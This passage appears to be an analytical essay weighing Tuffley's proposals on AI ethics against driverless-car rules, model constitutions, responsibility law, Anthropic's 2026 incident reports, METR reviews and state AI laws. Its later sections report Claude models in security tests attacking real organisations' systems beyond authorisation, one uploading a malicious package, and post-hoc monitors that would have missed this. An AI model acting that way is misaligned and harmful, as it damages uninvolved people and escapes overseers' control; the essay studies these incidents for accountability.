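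The reader also asks in the comment whether a car should damage property to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone. If preventing a death is worth $5 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, then avoiding that risk is worth $5. A car that gave people strict priority would still wreck a parked $40,000 van to avoid it. At that value per life, wrecking the van would be worthwhile only if it removed a risk of death of at least 0.8%, or one in 125.

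Many people would refuse to put a price on a life, but they would still have to decide which risks are too small to matter. All driving puts somebody at slight risk, so a car that gave safety absolute priority would never move. The commission accepts some unavoidable risk if automated driving reduces harm overall. Its rule about property needs a similar threshold. A public body should set it, because carmakers have a commercial interest in where it is set.

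Communities may also disagree about the rules. Tuffley hopes other countries will follow Germany, because he thinks a piecemeal approach would serve no one. But Germany's rules draw on its own constitutional law, including a court ruling that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others. The IEEE wants a car's priorities to reflect the laws and norms of the population where it drives, and another population might give more weight to the number of lives saved.

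The German rules are also a poor example of the bottom-up consensus that Tuffley called for in 2019. A minister appointed the 14 members of the commission, who included executives from Daimler and Volkswagen and representatives of motorists and consumers. They heard outside experts but mention no public consultation in their account of the procedure. A defender of the rules could reply that an elected government has a better claim to decide for road users than an association of engineers does. Tuffley doesn't discuss when a legitimate decree might be better than consensus.

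Badea and Artus (2021) argue in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem* that any rule, even an agreed one, can be interpreted in countless ways, including some that the people who wrote it would reject. They base this on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's claim that no rule can contain the criteria for its own application. In one of their examples, a machine that has to make people happy measures happiness by smiles and paralyses everyone's face into a grin. Adding more rules would not solve the problem, because each new rule would need interpreting too.

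Lütge says that a car should graze several people rather than kill one, and most people would agree. But the rule "minimise harm" doesn't settle how many broken legs are as bad as one death, or whether a small chance of killing someone is worse than a certain injury. He and the commission suggest that a neutral body keep a catalogue of scenarios with agreed standards. The catalogue would help much as decided cases help a judge, but engineers would still have to decide which scenario a new situation most resembles.

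The interpretation problem is easy to exaggerate, since people follow countless rules without agreeing on a theory of how they do it. A car that only brakes has few ways to misinterpret a rule. Badea and Artus themselves argue that the danger grows with a machine's power to affect the world. They suggest limiting that power, teaching by example and getting machines to interpret rules in light of the values behind them. But a machine can also draw the wrong lesson from examples.

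### Giving values to language models

The large language models behind chatbots face far more varied situations than a self-driving car does, so their developers cannot write a rule for each one. Some companies now publish long statements of how their models should behave and train the models to follow them. Tuffley's 2019 article predates this practice, but the IEEE's steps of identifying, implementing and evaluating norms are useful for examining it.

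*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its model, Claude. The 84-page document gives reasons for its values and is written primarily for Claude itself (Mor, Abend and colleagues, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). Fortune (2026) reports that Claude uses the principles during training to criticise and revise its own answers. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company also uses the document to produce artificial training data and rank responses. This training aims to make Claude more likely to give answers that fit the document. It is closer to the IEEE's bottom-up approach than to a list of rules that software checks.

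An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that models need to understand why the company wants certain behaviour, so that they can apply broad principles in new situations. This resembles Badea and Artus's advice to have machines interpret rules through values, though a written reason also needs interpreting. Anthropic still prohibits some things absolutely, such as helping with biological weapons. Fixed rules make sense there because one bad judgement could kill many people.

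OpenAI relies more on authority. Its *Model Spec* (2025) resolves conflicts through a "chain of command". *Sharing the latest Model Spec* gives the order as the company first, then the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user. Developers and users can override most of the guidelines, so a nursing home and a publisher of crime novels could set different norms for the same model.

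OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company does not want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. If models decided which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be making moral judgments on a very broad scale. This is a serious attempt to deal with moral disagreement, but OpenAI still sets the outer limits for everyone. *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0*, a critical commentary, calls the approach "deontological" and complains that many of the worked examples assume convenient circumstances. Such examples give a model little help with hard cases, where interpretation matters most.

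By Tuffley's standard, both documents are closer to decree than to consensus. Outside reviewers commented on Anthropic's constitution, and both companies let anyone reuse their texts. But each company decides what its own model should value, and the communities that use the model have no vote.

There is less public evidence about how well the training works. OpenAI acknowledged in October 2025 that the models it had released did not yet fully reflect its *Model Spec*. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* reports that the company had begun to measure how closely its models follow the document, but gives no figures. OpenAI's acknowledgement could refer to rare or frequent departures from the document, and a buyer would need to know how often they happen and in what kinds of conversation.

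A high score would still measure only agreement with the company's document. In *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025), LaCroix and Luccioni argue that no benchmark can show that a machine is ethical. Researchers have used moral dilemmas as test questions, but philosophers use dilemmas to expose disagreements between theories, so there are no agreed right answers. LaCroix and Luccioni think developers should instead make clear which values a system has and whose values they are. A nursing home choosing a chatbot would therefore need to test it on questions from its own residents, whatever the model's score against its maker's document.

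## Keeping people responsible for AI and its risks

A nursing home's chatbot may give a resident dangerous advice about medicine even after careful testing. Tuffley would hold the person using the AI responsible for it, as a driver or pilot is for a vehicle. He suggests extending the laws that apply to an unaided human to the "augmented human", because the machine is an extension of that person and not an independent party.

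The proposal would need few new laws, and it would stop people from blaming AI for their mistakes. Tuffley describes small law firms using AI to search documents before a trial, a task that large firms used to give to junior associates. If the software misses a document that a court has ordered the firm to hand over, the firm can't blame the software, just as it couldn't have blamed an associate.

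Tuffley also wants to make it illegal to program an AI to do harm, whether by negligence or on purpose, with a possible exception for "narrowly constrained military applications". The part about negligence is more useful, since few developers set out to hurt anyone and courts are used to judging whether someone took reasonable care. The part about intentional harm needs tighter wording. Companies that test network defences deliberately program software to break into computers, and their customers pay them to do it. Tuffley doesn't explain what would make a military use narrow enough, or who would decide.

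### Designers, organisations and users

A driver is to blame for speeding but not usually for brakes that the manufacturer fitted badly. With AI, even more people share control. In a hospital that uses software to recommend drug doses, the designers decide how to build and test it, the hospital decides which patients to use it for, and a doctor decides whether to follow each recommendation. If the software confuses milligrams with micrograms, the designers should answer for it. If the hospital's children's ward uses a system tested only on adults, the hospital should answer for that. A doctor who ignores a clear warning on the screen is responsible for doing so.

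The CAUL OER Collective chapter on professional ethics, from Tuffley's textbook, covers some of the duties of designers and organisations. It advises giving people only the access they need for their jobs, auditing security regularly and preparing a plan for incidents. It attributes most data breaches to basic security failures rather than sophisticated attacks.

Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects* describes the doctoral research of Tricia Griffin, who interviewed more than 40 senior AI developers. She would hold the companies that deploy AI, or their chief executives, legally responsible, but she also expects developers to account for their own choices. The "problem of many hands" makes this difficult, because hundreds of people may contribute to a product and each can plausibly blame the rest. Griffin recalls a developer who tried to balance fairness against safety without understanding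 the trade-off. Asking that developer to explain the choice in writing might have revealed the misunderstanding before anyone used the system.

The German guidelines for driverless cars, which Tuffley praised in 2017, don't fit his driver analogy well. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving held that automation shifts accountability from motorists to manufacturers, operators and the public bodies that set the rules. It also held that manufacturers must monitor the cars they have sold and improve them where reasonable. Someone asleep in a driverless taxi has no more control than a bus passenger. Tuffley could reply that the taxi company is now the driver. That keeps a human organisation responsible, but the analogy no longer helps to identify which one.

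### Records, investigations and public explanation

To divide responsibility fairly, people need to find out what happened. In the 2017 article republished by The Fifth Estate, Tuffley reports three measures from the German guidelines that would help.

| Measure | What an investigator could establish | What could remain unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A "black box" that continuously records events and who or what is in control | Whether the driver or the software had control, and when it changed hands | Why the software acted as it did |
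| An investigation by an independent federal agency | Whether the evidence supports the manufacturer's account or the driver's | Who should pay if everyone took reasonable care |
| Public explanation of the rules and the reasons for them | Whether the car followed its published rules, and what the driver could have known about them | Whether the rules were good ones |

Suppose that two seconds before a crash, a car asks its driver to take control, and the driver takes the wheel with half a second left. If the record showed only who had control at impact, the driver would appear responsible. A continuous record would show that the software had left the driver almost no time, which suggests the manufacturer was responsible.

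Tuffley says the agency should determine liability. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving suggested an agency to collect the lessons of accidents. One agency may struggle to do both, because engineers will speak less freely to an investigator who can hold their employer liable.

Tuffley also reports that outsiders may use a vehicle's data only with the owner's informed consent and if no harm results. Taken literally, this rule would let a driver who caused a crash withhold the recording that proves it. Investigators would need an exception, though a narrow one, since the same recording might show where the driver goes every day.

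### Three kinds of risk

Tuffley groups the risks of AI into programming errors, cyber-attacks and machines taking instructions too literally. He thinks people can manage all three.

To guard against programming errors, Tuffley proposes disciplined software engineering, especially model-based development, in which engineers describe a system precisely and check that description before relying on the finished software. He argues that software engineers who follow the right process can guarantee quality, just as a civil engineer can guarantee that a bridge won't fall down. He gives the example of the software that flies passenger planes.

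Tuffley relies on security professionals and tools such as blockchain to defend against cyber-attacks. A blockchain keeps copies of a record on many computers. He says an attacker would have to change every copy before the next update, which he considers impossible. This could protect a stored record such as a crash log, but it wouldn't stop someone from giving an AI false information, and the blockchain would then preserve the false entry.

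Tuffley recommends guarding against AI that takes instructions too literally with the safeguards that engineers apply to any safety-critical system. He discusses a thought experiment in which an AI is ordered to run a furniture factory as efficiently as possible. It replaces the workers with robots, decides that all humans are inefficient, then exterminates them and turns the planet into one big furniture factory. Tuffley replies that the people who set up such a factory would have to be highly intelligent and yet "abjectly and wilfully ignorant" of the problem.

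That is a reasonable reply to the story as told, but an ordinary oversight is enough to cause a smaller accident. An AI instructed to cut a factory's electricity bill might turn off the fans that remove sawdust from the air, because nobody had told it to protect the workers' lungs.

In an example Tuffley considers more realistic, an expert AI manages the treatment of a hospital's intensive-care patients. He thinks lawsuits and the 24-hour news cycle would deter the hospital from letting it make life-and-death decisions without medical staff. The threat of a lawsuit works only if the hospital would probably lose, so this safeguard depends on the law holding the hospital responsible. Giving staff the final say also doesn't ensure that they will think for themselves. Griffin, in the Maastricht University article, cites the Dutch child benefit scandal, which brought down a government. By her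 account, parents could lose their children because a judge relied on an algorithm's output instead of the evidence.

Tuffley concludes that AI's risks are real but manageable, and that people should explore using AI in a supportive role "with humans always in overall control". He argues that humanity has lived with fire, and more recently with increasingly lethal weapons, without destroying itself. But only a species that has survived can make this argument, so its survival is weak evidence about the next danger. Aviation is a better precedent because investigators have a long record of finding out why planes crash and getting the causes fixed.

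### Learned behaviour and the responsibility gap

The bridge comparison depends on engineers knowing how what they have built will behave. Tuffley writes that the code that governs an AI's behaviour is a human product. But a language model learns its behaviour in training, and no one writes code for what it should do when its task turns out to be impossible. Testers can try many situations, but they cannot calculate how the model will behave in all the others the way a civil engineer calculates the load on a beam.

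This can create a responsibility gap, where a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. Drivers are responsible for their cars largely because they can predict and control them. If a user could not have foreseen an AI's mistake, the organisation had tested the system properly and the developers had followed the best methods available, blaming any of them would seem unfair.

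The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving accepts that such cases will happen. It calls any killing by an automated car a wrong, but compares the car to an airbag that inflates improperly and kills someone. The manufacturer is not liable if it has done everything one could reasonably expect to prevent this. The victim's family has suffered a wrong but can hold nobody liable for it.

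A legislature could still make the manufacturer or an insurer compensate the family, whoever was at fault. That would not give the family anyone to blame, but if everyone was careful, perhaps nobody deserves blame. The gap should narrow as developers learn from experience, because a developer may be excused for not predicting a new kind of failure but not for ignoring one that other companies have already reported.

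### The 2026 security-test incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

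Human error clearly played a part. None of the instructions specified which systems the model could attack. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released products. Anthropic believes that isolating the tests from the internet, as it had intended, would have prevented the incidents. The textbook's advice to give people only the access they need applies equally to machines.

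Anthropic also found fault with the models. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Researchers later re-ran the model from points within the incident and varied that evidence. Stronger evidence made little difference, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

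Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed this was part of the exercise because the company had the same name as the fictional target. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped when it recognised that its surroundings were real, but continued in most re-runs.

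Anthropic calls the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness, the latter being a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm. It found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempts to conceal anything. In 2019 Tuffley doubted that an AI could be malicious without human programming, and these findings don't contradict him. But the models did harm without malice, and the people who set up the tests were not wilfully ignorant. The harm resembles his category of instructions taken too literally.

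Anthropic first disclosed three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and judged them closer to operational failures. In September it withdrew that judgment and admitted that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Investigators misread the cause at first even though they had a far fuller record than a car's black box would provide.

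A separate case makes it harder to blame the misconfiguration alone. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately allowed internet access. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or about 21%. The usual safeguards were off in this test as well.

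Organisations can answer for these incidents, so there is no responsibility gap. Anthropic trained the models and decided to run its own tests, and a partner company built the test environments. The bridge comparison fits less well, because Anthropic could not find a single root cause in its training for the biased reasoning. In a simulated version of one scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A bridge engineer would not accept either figure, though Anthropic warns that the simulation may be a poor guide to real-world behaviour.

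The incidents also show how much work "overall control" would involve. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and no human intervened between the model's actions. To look for further cases, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. At one minute per transcript, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 4,000 years to review them all, so the company used software to select 9.2 million and Claude to review those.

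Automated review can also miss problems. Anthropic found that new monitors designed to check a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they relied on the model's statement that the environment was simulated. The company's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught such behaviour in tests. People can therefore stay in control without reading everything, but only if someone keeps testing the monitors.

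### A low risk, but for what reason?

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the risk that its models could cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour their developers do not intend. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but they thought this was mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher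 risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

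METR's reason for its verdict counts against Tuffley's view that the risks are manageable, though he could cite the verdict itself in support. A model that can't yet do serious harm isn't necessarily well behaved. If limited capabilities are the main protection, that protection will weaken as models improve, unless safeguards improve too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, considers the separate danger from AI that automates research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

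### What three American states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI that partly match Tuffley's proposals. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. These disclosures resemble the public explanation Tuffley supports for driverless cars, although developers may redact trade secrets and security details.

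New York's law and the Illinois law of July 2026 use the same basic template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Illinois also requires an annual audit by an independent third party from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither of the other states requires this. The audit is the closest match to Tuffley's independent investigator, but it checks whether a company complies with the law and doesn't establish who was to blame for an accident. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company large enough to need an audit.

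California's law mainly requires developers to disclose risks, keep to their own plans and report "critical safety incidents". It doesn't contain the general ban on harmful programming that Tuffley called for. Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert the relevant authorities if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois allows 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so the public may never see them.

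The California Legislature defined a critical safety incident narrowly, as certain failures that kill or injure someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. By Anthropic's account, the security-test incidents were far less serious than this, so the company probably had no duty to report them under the California law.

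The 15 days also begin only when the developer discovers the incident. The earliest of Anthropic's four cases dates from January 2026, but the company found it only in August, after its first search had missed it. Even if the case had met California's definition, Anthropic would have had 15 days from that discovery to report it.
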